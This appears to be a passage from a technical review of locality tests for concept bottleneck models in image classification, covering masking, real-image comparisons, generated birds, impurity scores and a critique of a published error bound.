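These experiments are not quite locality tests, because Li and colleagues did not mark which words determine each concept, and their averages include attempts that replaced those words. Adding a token at the end is the closest they come to changing only what lies outside a concept's region, since every original word stays in place, but they don't report those attempts separately. A locality test would suit features tied to particular words, such as the name of a city, because a tester could keep the name fixed and search over the rest of the prompt. Whether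 a request is harmful can depend on every word in it, so the test would not suit a feature for harmful requests.

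## Testing with masked and real images

The gradient search can produce images that no camera would take, so a high score may be weak evidence about how a model handles photographs. Raman and colleagues therefore pair it with two milder tests. In masking, they cover part of a photograph and measure how much each concept's probability changes. In locality intervention, they compare the probabilities a model gives to unaltered images. Neither test searches all possible changes outside a concept's region, so a model can do well on both and still have high locality leakage.

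### Masking a region

Let m_j(x) be a copy of image x in which every feature in the local region of concept j has the same fixed value, η, and all other features stay as they were. Relevant masking covers the concept's own region:

(1/k) × Σ_j |g(m_j(x))_j − g(x)_j|

Irrelevant masking covers the region of some other concept, i, but still measures the change in concept j:

(1/k) × Σ_j average over i of |g(m_i(x))_j − g(x)_j|, where L_i(x) differs from L_j(x)

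For "white tail", relevant masking covers the tail, while irrelevant masking covers the beak, the crown and other parts in turn. A sound model should score high for relevant masking and low for irrelevant masking. If the regions don't overlap and η is a permitted value, every irrelevant mask is also an outside-region change that the gradient search could have found, so the irrelevant masking score can't exceed the true locality leakage.

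A score for relevant masking can be high without being close to 1. Suppose 10% of photographs show a white tail, and a model is certain and correct about every photograph. When a mask hides the tail and the model has no other evidence, its best estimate of the probability of a white tail is 0.1. The model's probability then falls by 0.9 in the 10% of photographs with a white tail and rises by 0.1 in the other 90%, an average change of 0.18. In general, a concept present in a share b of the images gives an ideal score of 2b(1 − b), which is at most 0.5.

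The fill value η matters too. Take the good and bad linear predictors from the explanation of the search, with logits of 6x₁ − 3 − 0.5x₃ − 0.3x₄ and 3 − 6x₃. The original input is again (1, 0, 0, 0) and the concept's region is x₁. If x₃ and x₄ form the region of another concept, the scores are:

| Predictor | Fill value η | Relevant masking | Irrelevant masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0 | 0.905 | 0 |
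| Bad | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 0.5 | 0.453 | 0.022 |
| Bad | 0.5 | 0 | 0.453 |

With η = 0, irrelevant masking does not reveal the bad predictor's dependence on x₃, because x₃ was already 0. The same happens when a tester puts a black mask over a black wing.

### Results on birds and everyday objects

Raman and colleagues applied these measures to CUB and COCO. In CUB, they masked one body part at a time, using the trimmed discs, and measured all the concepts about that part together. In COCO, they picked ten objects at random as concepts, selected 2,621 photographs that each contained at least two of them, and masked the objects' bounding boxes. The baseline model for both datasets was a jointly trained CBM built on Inception-v3, a convolutional network.

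| Model | Dataset | Relevant masking | Irrelevant masking | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline CBM | CUB | 0.113 | 0.107 | 0.006 |
| Baseline CBM | COCO | 0.144 | 0.095 | 0.049 |
| Label-free CBM | CUB | 0.053 | 0.052 | 0.001 |
| Probabilistic CBM | CUB | 0.008 | 0.007 | 0.001 |

These are changes in probability, not losses of accuracy. If every probability of 0.95 fell to 0.84, the score would be 0.11, but every yes-or-no prediction would stay the same.

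On CUB, covering the part of the bird that a concept describes had almost the same effect as covering a different part. The baseline's relevant score was also low, at 0.113. The ideal score is at most 0.375 if a typical bird has one attribute from each of CUB's 28 groups, which means a quarter of the 112 concepts are present. Raman and colleagues conclude that concept predictors use the whole photograph rather than the concept's region.

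One weakness of the CUB result is that the masks may not hide the whole part. A trimmed disc stops halfway to the centre of the neighbouring part, so it can leave much of a wing visible. Even a sound predictor's confidence could then remain high.

Bounding boxes in COCO often overlap, so a mask over a bowl may also hide the apple inside it, which raises the irrelevant score even for a sound model. Objects absent from a photograph also have no box to mask. If the average counts them as unchanged, a perfect model would score only about 0.2 on a photograph with two of the ten objects, and 0.144 would no longer look especially low. Testers should therefore report present and absent concepts separately.

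Low scores don't show that the other two designs are sound, because a model that gave every photograph the same probabilities would also score 0 on both measures. The probabilistic CBM comes close to doing this. It also has a separate measure of uncertainty, and a test that records only the probability would miss any rise in it. The label-free model's figures cover only the body parts that appear in both CUB and its own list of concepts, so they aren't strictly comparable with the baseline's.

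### The covered tail

Raman and colleagues also ran a closer test on tails, which avoids the problem of partly visible parts. They covered the tail with full, untrimmed discs, with radii from 1% to 30% of the image's side, and measured the effect on predictions of tail colour and tail shape. They included only predictions that started with at least 75% confidence, and expected confidence to move towards 50% once the tail was hidden.

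Larger discs changed the predictions more, but even large ones did not lower the confidence much. In one photograph, a disc with a radius of 15% (about 7% of the image's area) hides the whole tail, yet the model remains confident about the tail's colour. It may be inferring the colour from the chest, as it has to when a branch hides the tail. The inference may well be correct, but a reader who sees "white tail" among the reasons for a prediction will assume that the model detected a white tail in the picture.

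An earlier experiment in the 2023 version suggests which other pixels matter. Raman and colleagues trained a three-layer network on CUB and masked images with full discs, trimmed discs, or discs in random places. Full discs changed the concept predictions much more than either of the others. For instance, covering the neck along with the crown affected the prediction for the crown's colour. Trimmed discs may have had less effect partly because they are smaller. Random discs have the same radius as full ones but often land on the background, so their weaker effect suggests that the network relied more on neighbouring parts of the bird than on the background.

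The colour of the mask made less difference. Raman and colleagues repeated the CUB test using the average colour of the whole dataset instead of zero. They avoided using each photograph's own average because a blue bird would produce a bluish mask, which would give away the answer for "blue tail". The average colour had weaker effects than zero, but the pattern was the same. Covering the throat still changed predictions about the tail, and covering the back still had little effect on predictions about the back.

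### What a mask adds to the picture

A mask removes information, but it also adds a shape that was not in the photograph. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out small square patches in photographs from ImageNet, a large collection sorted into everyday categories, and ran them through the network ResNet-50. The network classified a flatworm with some patches missing as a "crossword puzzle", a "jigsaw puzzle" or a "cliff dwelling", whether they had removed the most important patches, the least important ones or a random selection. Once a quarter of the image was gone, the network's answers were largely unrelated to the original subject.

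Jain and colleagues also ranked the patches by importance in several ways, including at random, and removed the top-ranked patches first. ResNet-50's predictions changed at about the same rate under every ranking, because the damage done by masking hid the differences between important and unimportant patches.

Something similar may have happened on CUB, where relevant and irrelevant masks had nearly equal effects on another convolutional network. If any large disc disturbs the network, the irrelevant score overstates how much the network normally uses other parts of the bird. A general disturbance doesn't explain the low relevant score as well, because it would usually add to the effect of hiding the right part. The covered tail is therefore stronger evidence against the model than the irrelevant masking score of 0.107.

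Vision transformers largely avoid the problem. These networks cut an image into square pieces and process the pieces as a set, so a tester can delete the pieces that cover the tail instead of painting over them. In experiments by Jain and colleagues, a transformer usually kept its original answer or gave a reasonable one based on what remained. However, the deleted region has to follow the grid of pieces, which are often 16 pixels wide, and that is coarse for a beak. For convolutional networks, training with half of the patches randomly blacked out reduced the bias considerably. But this training produces a different model, and its scores may not apply to the model being explained.

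The outline of a mask can also reveal what the mask is meant to hide. If a tester cuts out a tail exactly along its edge, "long tail" is still easy to judge from the silhouette. A rectangular box over a narrow diagonal object such as a fork reveals less about the object's shape, although the box's proportions are still a clue. A disc of fixed size reveals little beyond the part's position.

Research on saliency maps has measured this effect. Evaluators delete the pixels that a map marks as important and check how far the classifier's accuracy falls. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) found that the shape of the deleted area alone carried almost as much information about the image's class as the whole altered image did. When every deleted pixel has the same colour, a network can recover the shape from where that colour occurs. The paper's alternative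 procedure, ROAD, fills in the deleted pixels in a way intended to prevent this.

ROAD reduces leakage through the shape of removed pixels but doesn't eliminate it. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) blurred the saliency maps before using them, which can't add information about the classifier. The blurring still changed the ROAD results in most comparisons, so the shape of the deleted area still mattered. This leakage remains a concern in recent work such as *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026), which adds ROAD to the standard deletion tests because of it. In a locality test, the tester can compare an exact mask with a disc that covers the same part. If the model stays confident only under the exact mask, it is probably using the outline.

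### Comparing real images

Locality intervention avoids artificial shapes by using only images from the dataset. For concept j and image x, it is:

max |g(x′)_j − g(x)_j|, where x′ is a real image with the same true value of concept j as x

Raman and colleagues then take the largest result over all concepts. Suppose two photographs show birds with white tails, but one bird has a black head and the other a red one. If the model gives "white tail" a probability of 0.95 for the first bird and 0.30 for the second, locality intervention is at least 0.65. A low value means a concept's score stays steady when the other concepts vary.

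The team used this measure to study how the variety of the training data affects concept predictors. The drawings with four shapes have 16 possible combinations, and a model might see only some of them in training. In the 2024 version of the paper, models trained on half of the combinations learned those perfectly but got 25% of concept predictions wrong. Locality intervention fell to 0 only when training included about 75% of the combinations. In the 2025 version, training on 50% of the combinations reduced it to 0.06 for the drawings and 0.14 for CUB and COCO.

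This is evidence that the variety of concept combinations matters more than the number of images, since more copies of the same combinations would not have helped. That variety is hard to get from photographs. CUB's labels are species-wide, so its 200 species provide at most 200 combinations of 112 concepts, and nobody can photograph a combination that no bird has.

The 0.14 reported for photographs, however, probably comes from a limited number of comparisons or involves some averaging, rather than being the largest difference between any two photographs. CUB models get about 3% of concept predictions wrong, and a single confident mistake can bring the maximum close to 1.

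Locality intervention is also not strictly a test of changes outside the region, because its formula compares whole images and the pixels inside the region change too. Two white tails can differ in brightness, angle and sharpness. A predictor that used only the tail might output 0.98 for one and 0.60 for the other, giving a locality intervention of 0.38 even though its locality leakage was 0. In the drawings, if a given shape always looks the same, the region's pixels are identical in both images, so the comparison isolates changes outside the region.

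A low value can be misleading too. If every white-tailed bird in the dataset has a pale belly, a predictor that looks only at the belly will give them all similar scores.

In 2023, the team had run a harsher test by training models on only 20 of the 288 combinations of attributes in dSprites, a set of simple drawings. Concept accuracy across all 288 was 64%, compared with 58% when models were trained on only five combinations, so quadrupling the variety helped little. The predicted lists of concepts also tended to be close to lists in the training data, as if the models were matching each drawing to one from training.

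The 64% is lower than the score from calling every concept absent in every drawing, which by simple counting would be right 67% of the time. That score is so high because the 18 concepts include six for size and four for rotation, and only one in each of those groups can be true at a time. But 20 combinations are only 7% of the total, so the test shows how badly models can generalise from very narrow data, not how they behave with a typical dataset.

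### Replacing the background

Moving the bird to a new scene is a more natural way to change the input outside the concept's region. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, did this for explanations fitted to a network after training. Their method extends concept activation vectors, which represent a concept as a single direction in activation space. It trains a classifier on 200 images with the concept and 200 without it to find the regions of activation space where the concept is mostly present. These regions consist of activations, not areas of the image.

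The method then computes, for each species, the share of photographs that fall in each concept's region. One such explanation might be that the network associates crows with black wings. Crabbé and van der Schaar checked the explanations by comparing these shares with the true share of photographs that show the concept. On ordinary CUB test photographs, the correlation was 0.86, compared with 0.52 for explanations based on concept activation vectors.

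For the background test, Crabbé and van der Schaar cut out each bird along its outline and placed it on a random scene from Places365, a photo collection. The correlation fell only from 0.86 to 0.82. They conclude that the explanations are robust to changes of background, which seems right for the averages they measured.

The test provides much weaker evidence about individual concepts. The whole bird stays in the picture, so the test cannot detect a "white tail" classifier that relies on the head. The underlying network was trained to name species, and a concept classifier that simply recognised the species would also get a high correlation. Averaging over a species can also hide large changes in single photographs. A test of locality would record each concept's change in each photograph and would replace other parts of the bird as well as the scenery.

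The same paper includes an adversarial test on handwritten digits, where the concepts are features such as loops and vertical lines. When every test image was altered, the correlation fell from 0.99 to 0.90. The alterations were meant to change the predicted digit, not the concepts. The modest fall is not surprising, because Sinha and colleagues found that attacks aimed only at the label rarely remove concepts from CBMs.

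### Birds made by image generators

Image generators can now produce combinations of attributes that photographers can't find. Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025), in *SUB*, created 38,400 realistic pictures of 33 CUB species, each with one attribute replaced, such as a Blue Jay with a yellow crown. Asking a generator for this bird directly usually produces an ordinary Blue Jay, so they generate two pictures in parallel from the same random noise, one of the altered Blue Jay and one of any bird with a yellow crown. Early on, they average the two wherever the generator's predictions for them are similar, which carries the yellow crown over to the jay. They gradually reduce the averaging and discard the second picture at the end.

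For each combination, they generated 500 pictures, kept the 50 in which a separate vision model was most confident of the new attribute, and had people check samples of the result. They then tested whether CBMs trained on real photographs would detect the new attribute and no longer detect the old one.

| Model | New attribute detected | Old attribute correctly absent | Concept accuracy on real CUB photographs |
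|---|---|---|---|
| CBM, independent training | 40.8% | 51.6% | 96.7% |
| CBM, joint training | 34.3% | 54.0% | 96.9% |
| CBM, independent, labels for each photograph | 32.8% | 73.6% | 85.3% |
| Separate network for each concept | 0.39% | 100% | 79.4% |
| Concept embedding model | 45.7% | 87.2% | 81.3% |
| People | 94.0% | 96.8% | 82.5% |

The two columns on altered birds need to be read together, because a model that reports every attribute as absent scores 0% in one and 100% in the other. The separate networks did almost exactly that. The jointly trained CBM did badly on both, and reported the old attribute in 46% of the pictures that no longer showed it. Its average over the two columns is 44%, below the 50% expected from random guessing, even though it classified 97% of the concepts in ordinary photographs correctly. For the Blue Jay with a yellow crown, one CBM returned exactly the same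 concepts as for a normal Blue Jay. Bader and colleagues take this as strong evidence that such models infer the concepts from the species.

Replacing the species-wide labels, an obvious possible cause, with the original labels for each photograph did not solve the problem. Models trained on the original labels reported the old attribute less often but missed the new one more often. Generated pictures may also be harder for these models for reasons unrelated to the altered attribute. Bader and colleagues reduced this concern somewhat by keeping only the 33 species whose generated pictures a separate bird classifier always recognised.

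Vision-language models, which label-free CBMs depend on, had similar difficulties despite far larger training sets. They had to choose one attribute from a group (such as one crown colour) or none. The best of the six models picked the new attribute 46.8% of the time, compared with 92.4% for people and 9.3% for random choice. All six chose the original attribute in at least 18% of cases.

These pictures complement an outside-region test because they change the concept's own region, which lets the tester check whether the score changes too. If the "yellow crown" score stays low when the crown turns yellow, either the score depends on something else or the model fails to recognise this particular crown. The same pictures could also show whether changing the crown affects the "white belly" score, which should stay the same. That would not be a strict test, because the generator redraws the whole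 bird and slightly changes the belly's pixels too. For a strict test, the tester would have the generator redraw everything except the belly, paste the original belly pixels back, and discard any picture in which the new light or shadows alter the belly's apparent colour.

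## What a high or low score shows about an explanation

High leakage proves that a concept's score can change greatly while its region stays the same, but it doesn't show why. The predictor may have learned to use the belly to predict "white tail", it may respond erratically to surroundings that never occurred in training, or the search may have used pixel values that no image can contain. These causes can produce the same leakage but have very different consequences for someone reading the explanation.

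### Three causes of high leakage

A learned shortcut is the most damaging cause because it affects ordinary photographs. Saralajew and colleagues found one in the CUB models that compute each concept score from a single patch 33 pixels wide. They checked whether the highest-scoring patch for each concept was near the right body part, within 15% of the diagonal of the box around the bird. In models trained on species-wide labels, 80% of patches for head concepts passed, but only 18% of those for body concepts did. With the original labels for each photograph, the figures were 59% and 46%, though only 8% of patches for tail concepts still passed. The models trained on species-wide labels had learned to use the head, which identifies the species, in place of other parts.

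Training can also leave a network sensitive to features that don't help it make predictions. Suppose a pixel outside the region has the value 0 in every training image. In the network's first layer, the gradient for that pixel's weight is the pixel's value times an error term, so it is always 0. Without a penalty on large weights, the weight keeps the random value it had before training. It has no effect on any training image, but it affects the score once the search changes the pixel.

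Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, prove a more general version of this result. Their networks have one hidden layer of m units, and the training data occupy only some of the d possible directions, leaving ℓ directions unused. If k hidden units are active on an input, then with high probability the part of the gradient that lies in the unused directions has a length of at least

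√(kℓ / 2md)

When half the units are active and half the directions are unused, this is about 0.35. Under further conditions, a small change in the unused directions is provably enough to reverse the network's answer.

The drawings of squares and triangles leave almost every direction unused. If each shape always looks the same, a drawing with four shapes is a fixed picture plus four yes-or-no differences, so the training set occupies only five dimensions, however many pixels each drawing has. The theorem doesn't cover convolutional networks, which apply the same weights all over the image, so it can only suggest an explanation for their leakage. Unused directions probably aren't the whole explanation, because leakage in deep networks remained high after Raman and colleagues added random noise, which makes every pixel vary. But small amounts of noise do little to prepare a network for the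 large changes the search can make.

Impossible pixel values are the least informative cause of high leakage. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that multiplying almost any input by a large enough number makes a ReLU network nearly certain of some class. They point out that the proof doesn't directly apply to images, because it needs unlimited inputs and pixel values have a fixed range. However, the published search for locality leakage doesn't limit pixel values outside the region. The theorem shows that extreme confidence far from the data is normal for these networks, but it doesn't guarantee a leakage of 1, since the network could become more certain of its original answer.

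### Telling the causes apart

Because the shapes were independent, the networks could not have learned a correlation between them, apart from small ones that arise by chance in a finite sample. The networks also classified every shape correctly, so replacing the neighbouring shapes with other squares and triangles would not change any yes-or-no prediction. The search must therefore have found patterns or values that never occur in the drawings.

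For photographs, if leakage is high when pixel values are unlimited but low when they must stay in their valid range, impossible values caused the leakage. If leakage is high even with valid values, but the score barely changes when the tester pastes the tail into other real photographs, the model is sensitive to unusual surroundings. If the pasted images also change the score a lot, the model probably depends on something that occurs in ordinary photographs, and the tester should look for a shortcut. Visible edges around the pasted tail could also affect the score, so it helps to swap tails between photographs where they look similar and check that the score barely changes.

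*Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) makes a similar distinction for image classifiers. It counts a model as relying on the background if the model classifies an object correctly against a background from the same class, but a background from a random class changes the answer or lowers the correct class's probability by at least 0.20. It separately checks whether other corruptions of the background still disturb the model when the background's final effect is below 0.02. A tester could use the same two measurements for a concept score, with the concept's region in place of the object.

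### Is this ordinary adversarial vulnerability?

In the August 2024 version of their paper, Raman and colleagues argue that concept scores should both provide the information needed to predict the label and explain the prediction to people. Accuracy measures only whether they do the first. If irrelevant features can change a score, a reader can't tell whether the score reflects the concept. Raman and colleagues also argue that a predictor using only relevant features should be less affected by noise and easier to reuse for other tasks.

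One objection is that high leakage may just reflect the vulnerability of nearly all image networks to adversarial examples. Sinha and Zhang attribute this vulnerability mainly to the large number of input features, which lets small changes greatly affect the prediction. If high leakage is just another instance of this vulnerability, it would be no more of a problem for explanations than for predictions in general.

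Raman and colleagues rightly reply that their search has a different purpose from an adversarial attack, but the same weakness in the network could still produce both results. They also find high leakage surprising on such simple drawings. The theorem by Melamed and colleagues weakens this argument. Its lower bound on sensitivity grows as the data leave more directions unused, so at least for the simplest networks, we should expect high leakage most on simple drawings.

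The masking results on birds answer the objection better, because nobody chose those masks to fool the model. The paper acknowledges that its measures are not exhaustive, and that a model that respects locality might still fail on distorted images because they are unlike its training data. Comparing real images avoids the distortion, but real datasets rarely contain the pairs of images needed.

Much of the disagreement depends on what "white tail: 0.95" means. A reader may take it to mean that the model found a white tail in this photograph by looking at the tail. High leakage makes this less certain but doesn't refute it, since the model might use only the tail on ordinary photographs and still fail on strange ones. A reader may also take the score as a guarantee that holds whatever surrounds the tail, and high leakage at valid pixel values does refute that. The guarantee matters most when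 someone might alter the image on purpose, for example by manipulating a scan to support a false insurance claim.

### Controls

The most useful control is an equal search inside the concept's region. For a concept named "tail", the tester searches for the most damaging change to the tail alone and compares the result with the outside search. If the model is generally fragile but mainly uses the tail, it should be much easier to change by altering the tail than by altering the rest of the input. If the outside search has more effect, the concept's name is misleading, even if the model is fragile everywhere.

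*A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (2022) provides a precedent by adding random noise to the object and to the background separately, then dividing the difference in performance by the largest difference possible given the model's general resistance to noise. The result runs from −1 to 1 and is higher for models that are relatively more sensitive to noise in the object. For ships and birds, the models were often more sensitive to noise in the background.

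The two searches need the same budget, and the way the tester defines it matters because the outside area is usually much larger. Suppose a linear predictor has one feature inside the region with a weight of 6, and 10,000 features outside it with weights of 0.001 or −0.001:

| Limit on the change | Largest change in logit from inside | Largest change in logit from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Each feature may move by 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
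| Total distance may be 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.01 |

The outside search has the larger effect when the limit applies to each feature, because it can change 10,000 features at once, but the inside search has 60 times the effect when the limit applies to total distance. Because the result can depend on the type of limit, the 2022 study repeated its analysis with noise of equal total size and got similar results. If both searches can push the probability to the opposite extreme, the tester should compare the smallest change each needs to move it across 0.5.

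A second control compares different areas outside the region. If the model uses a shortcut, changing another part of the bird should affect the concept score more than changing a randomly chosen area. Saralajew and colleagues tested the patch-based model trained on species-wide labels by blurring one body part at a time and measuring the drop in concept scores, which in this model run from −1 to 1. Blurring the part that the concept describes lowered its score by 0.44 on average. Blurring an unrelated part lowered it by 0.28, and a random mask lowered it by 0.08. The blur itself therefore accounts for little of the effect of unrelated parts, which supports the conclusion that the model had learned a shortcut.

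### When the tests disagree

A model can do badly in one test of locality and well in another. The journal version of the paper by Raman and colleagues reports these results for the drawings:

| Model | Locality leakage | Relevant masking | Irrelevant masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline CBM | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.724 | 0.380 | 0.355 |

The baseline has the highest possible leakage, but its masking scores are almost ideal. Half of the shapes are squares, so the ideal score for relevant masking is 0.5. But a score of 0.5 doesn't show that the model became uncertain. A model that is certain and correct about every visible shape would also score 0.5 if it gave every covered shape the same probability of being a square, even 0 or 1.

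The baseline's irrelevant masking score of 0.052 is consistent with its leakage, because blanking out another shape is only one of the many changes the search can make.

In the concept embedding model, covering the wrong shape has almost as much effect as covering the right one. Ranking the two models by leakage would favour this model, while ranking them by masking would strongly favour the baseline. The masking scores are more relevant to someone whose images may have parts hidden by other objects, and the baseline looks better for that use. Neither model is safe against deliberate manipulation. The embedding model's measured leakage is also only a lower bound, and it may be lower than the baseline's because the search worked less well on a much deeper network. Averaging the tests into one number would hide these differences, so testers should report them separately.

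### Why a low score can mislead

A predictor that gives "white tail" a probability of 0.1 for every image scores 0 on locality leakage, locality intervention and both masking tests. If 10% of birds have white tails, it also predicts the concept correctly 90% of the time. Low leakage is a good sign only if the predicted probability also responds to changes in the concept's own region.

Some trained models come closer to this extreme than their accuracy suggests. Saralajew and colleagues report that Jeon and colleagues found that concept scores in label-free CBMs kept 87–90% of their value after the concept's region was deleted. In their own test of a concept embedding model, blurring the correct body part lowered a concept's probability by only 0.034, compared with 0.017 for a random mask and 0.031 for an unrelated part. A tester who checked only unrelated parts would conclude that this model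 respects locality very well.

A predictor can also use the wrong property of the right region. Suppose most white-tailed species in a dataset have long tails, and a model predicts "white tail" from the tail's length. Its leakage is 0 because it uses nothing outside the tail. It also passes the masking test, because covering the tail changes the score. But it would give a long black tail a high score for "white tail". To catch this, the tester has to recolour the tail without changing its shape, then change its length without changing its colour. Only the first change should affect the score.

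### Impurity scores

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation*, designed the two impurity scores that Raman and colleagues compared with leakage. Both use the AUC, which is the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen image with a concept higher than a randomly chosen image without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

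The oracle impurity score (OIS) measures how much each learned concept score reveals about the other concepts:

1. For every pair of concepts i and j, train a small network to predict the true value of j from the learned score for i, and record its AUC.
2. Do the same using the true value of i instead of the learned score.
3. Subtract the second table of AUCs from the first, square the differences, add them up and take the square root.
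4. Multiply by 2/k, where k is the number of concepts.

A score of 0 means the learned scores reveal exactly as much about other concepts as the true values do, so concepts that are naturally correlated don't count against the model. The maximum is 1.

The niche impurity score (NIS) measures information about a concept that is spread over several learned scores. For each concept, the test discards the learned scores most strongly correlated with that concept and predicts the concept from the rest. The NIS is the AUC of these predictions, averaged over all concepts and over a range of thresholds for what to discard. A value near 0.5 means the remaining scores predict the concepts no better than chance, while 1 means they are enough to predict every concept.

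In the experiments by Raman and colleagues, leakage varied widely, but OIS stayed between 0.05 and 0.10 and NIS between 0.41 and 0.47, which are very low impurity scores. With four concepts, an OIS of 0.10 could come from AUCs of 0.56 where 0.50 was expected. Parisini and colleagues found that OIS can be above zero even for a model without concept leakage, so a value this small may be noise. A NIS below 0.5 is worse than guessing, which probably reflects chance variation too. When Parisini's team compared pairs of models, NIS actually tended to be lower for the model with more concept leakage.

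Even perfect versions of these scores could not detect the leakage in the drawings. Suppose a model is certain and correct about every concept in every test image. Its concept scores then equal the true values, so they contain no extra information and OIS should be 0. Its locality leakage can still be 1, because that depends on altered images outside the test set. The low impurity scores and the high leakage therefore do not contradict each other.

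### When a changed concept matters

A large change in one concept does not always change the label. Suppose a linear label predictor scores a gull 1.5 points above a tern, and the weight for "white tail" is 1.0 higher for the gull than for the tern. If the search lowers that concept's probability from 0.95 to 0.05, the gull's lead falls by 0.9 points, from 1.5 to 0.6, and the label stays the same. If the gull had led by only 0.5 points, the label would have changed. The search may also alter other concepts, so the tester has to run the whole model on the altered image to see whether the label changes.

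A tester can check whether one concept caused a change of label by resetting that concept's probability to its original value while keeping the altered image. If the original label returns, the change in that concept was necessary for the change in label. This works best in a plain CBM, where the label depends only on the concept scores. In a concept embedding model, the two vectors for each concept also come from the altered image, so restoring the probability may not restore the label.

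In such models the label can also change while the explanation stays almost the same. When Saralajew and colleagues blurred the part that a concept describes, the concept embedding model's species prediction changed in 19.4% of cases, although the concept's probability fell by only 0.034 on average. They also trained a linear classifier to predict the species from the model's concept scores alone, and it was right 69.7% of the time, compared with 76.9% for the full model. The gap was larger when the models learned from labels for each photograph, at 52.2% against 67.5%. A classifier given the model's internal vectors closed most or all of the gap, so those vectors contain information about the species that is missing from the scores shown to the reader.

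*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) describes a broader group of models that give the label predictor extra information about the image alongside the concepts, and notes that removing this information can make the labels much less accurate. These models can have low locality leakage even when the label depends heavily on something the explanation leaves out.

A wrong concept can matter even if the label is right, as with a falsely reported bone spur. Relying on the wrong region can also undermine users' corrections to concept scores. If the "curved beak" score tracks the species rather than the beak, the label predictor learns to treat it as evidence of the species. Saralajew and colleagues point out that a user who corrects the score by looking at the beak then supplies a different kind of information from what the predictor learned to use. They did not test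 whether such corrections make the labels worse.

Using context can be reasonable. *Noise or Signal* (2020) found that image classifiers depended on backgrounds even when the object was visible, but it also notes that people use context and may need it when an object is blurry. If a model infers a hidden tail's colour from the chest, this may not matter to a user who only wants the likely colour, but it matters a lot to someone using the explanation to check whether the model can detect the tail.

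### Predicting a concept from other concepts

Raman and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument that accurate concept predictors can ignore the right region. Theorem 6.1 in the journal version concerns a model that already knows some concepts perfectly and has to predict another, concept j. Suppose there are s informative values among the known concepts. An informative value might be "white belly is present", which makes "white tail" likely. Each one has to satisfy two conditions:

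- When it occurs, it correctly indicates the value of concept j with probability at least 1 − α.
- It occurs with probability at least β.

The theorem says that some predictor can then get concept j wrong with probability at most

α + (1 − β)^s

using only the known concepts. The proof constructs this predictor. It goes through the informative values in order, stops at the first one that occurs in the image, and predicts whatever that value indicates. If none occurs, it predicts that concept j is absent. The term α is meant to cover errors after stopping, and (1 − β)^s is meant to cover cases in which no informative value occurs.

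The theorem is false as stated because its proof assumes that the known concepts are independent when it multiplies the probabilities that each informative value fails to occur. Suppose five known concepts are copies of a single fair coin flip, so they are all 1 or all 0. If they are 1, concept j is also 1, and if they are 0, a separate fair coin flip decides concept j.

For each of the five concepts, 1 is an informative value with α = 0 and β = 0.5, so the theorem gives an upper bound on the error of 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. But all five concepts are 0 half the time, and then no predictor can do better than guessing, so the lowest possible error is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

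The theorem would still fail if the known concepts were required to be independent, because its proof also assumes that an informative value stays equally reliable after earlier ones have failed to occur. Suppose the five known concepts are independent fair coins. Concept j is 1 if at least two of them are 1, and otherwise a sixth fair coin decides it. When one known concept is 1, concept j is 0 only if the other four are all 0, with probability 1/16, and the sixth coin also gives 0. Thus α is 1/32, and the theorem's bound is 1/32 + 1/32 = 0.0625. Fewer than two of the five known concepts are 1 with probability 6/32, and in those cases the best predictor is wrong half the time. Its error is therefore 3/32, or about 0.094, which again exceeds the bound.

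A safe bound needs neither assumption:

s × α + the probability that no informative value occurs

The predictor can be wrong after stopping only if some informative value occurs and indicates the wrong answer. The probability of this is at most α for each value, so it is at most s × α for all s values. The remaining errors can happen only when no informative value occurs, so the total error is at most s × α plus the probability that none occurs. This bound is 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 for the five copies of one coin, and 5/32 + 1/32, or about 0.19, for the five separate coins. Both bounds are above the best possible error, as they should be.

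The theorem's qualitative point still holds. Suppose half the birds in a dataset have white bellies, 95% of these have white tails, and 95% of the others don't. A predictor that uses only belly colour gets "white tail" right 95% of the time, so its true error is 0.05. The safe bound on its error is 2 × 0.05 = 0.10, since one of the two informative values always occurs. The published bound is 0.05 + 0.5² = 0.30, which is looser than necessary here.

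Raman and colleagues connect s with the complexity of the dataset and suggest that more complex predictors could achieve lower errors, in line with their results for larger networks. But adding more copied coins raises s without adding any information, which is a problem for this reading. The theorem also guarantees only that such a predictor exists, not that training will find it. The patch-based models that used the head for other body parts are better evidence that training does find such shortcuts.

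The theorem is not useful for the drawings. Squares and triangles are equally likely and independent, so knowing the other shapes still leaves a 50% chance of being wrong about the next one. α is therefore at least 0.5, and the bound is no better than guessing.

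## Making concept predictions depend on the right region

Training rewards an ordinary concept predictor for getting "white tail" right, but gives it no information about where the tail is. The fixes that take the least work change only the network or the way it trains, without adding this information. Fixes that take more work add annotated regions, better labels or a new design.

### Cheap changes to the network and its training

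In the journal version of their paper, Raman and colleagues advise developers to use smaller networks, designs that represent each concept more richly, and data with varied combinations of concepts, which had made scores steadier across real images. Small networks are of limited use, because even the shallowest convolutional networks tested had a leakage of at least 0.4, and the researchers note that small models cannot learn CUB or COCO.

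The evidence for richer designs is mixed. On the drawings of squares and triangles, the probabilistic CBM had a leakage of 0.635, compared with 1.000 for a plain CBM. But covering a different shape from the one a concept describes changed the probabilistic CBM's probabilities by 0.329, compared with 0.052 for the plain CBM. The paper also says the probabilistic model has a larger gap between relevant and irrelevant masking on COCO, but its figures show a smaller gap, 0.016 against 0.049. Only the ratio of the two masking scores is larger.

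Stopping training early didn't help, because no stopping point gave both high concept accuracy and low leakage. After 30 or more passes through the data, the networks had perfect concept accuracy but leakage of at least 0.9.

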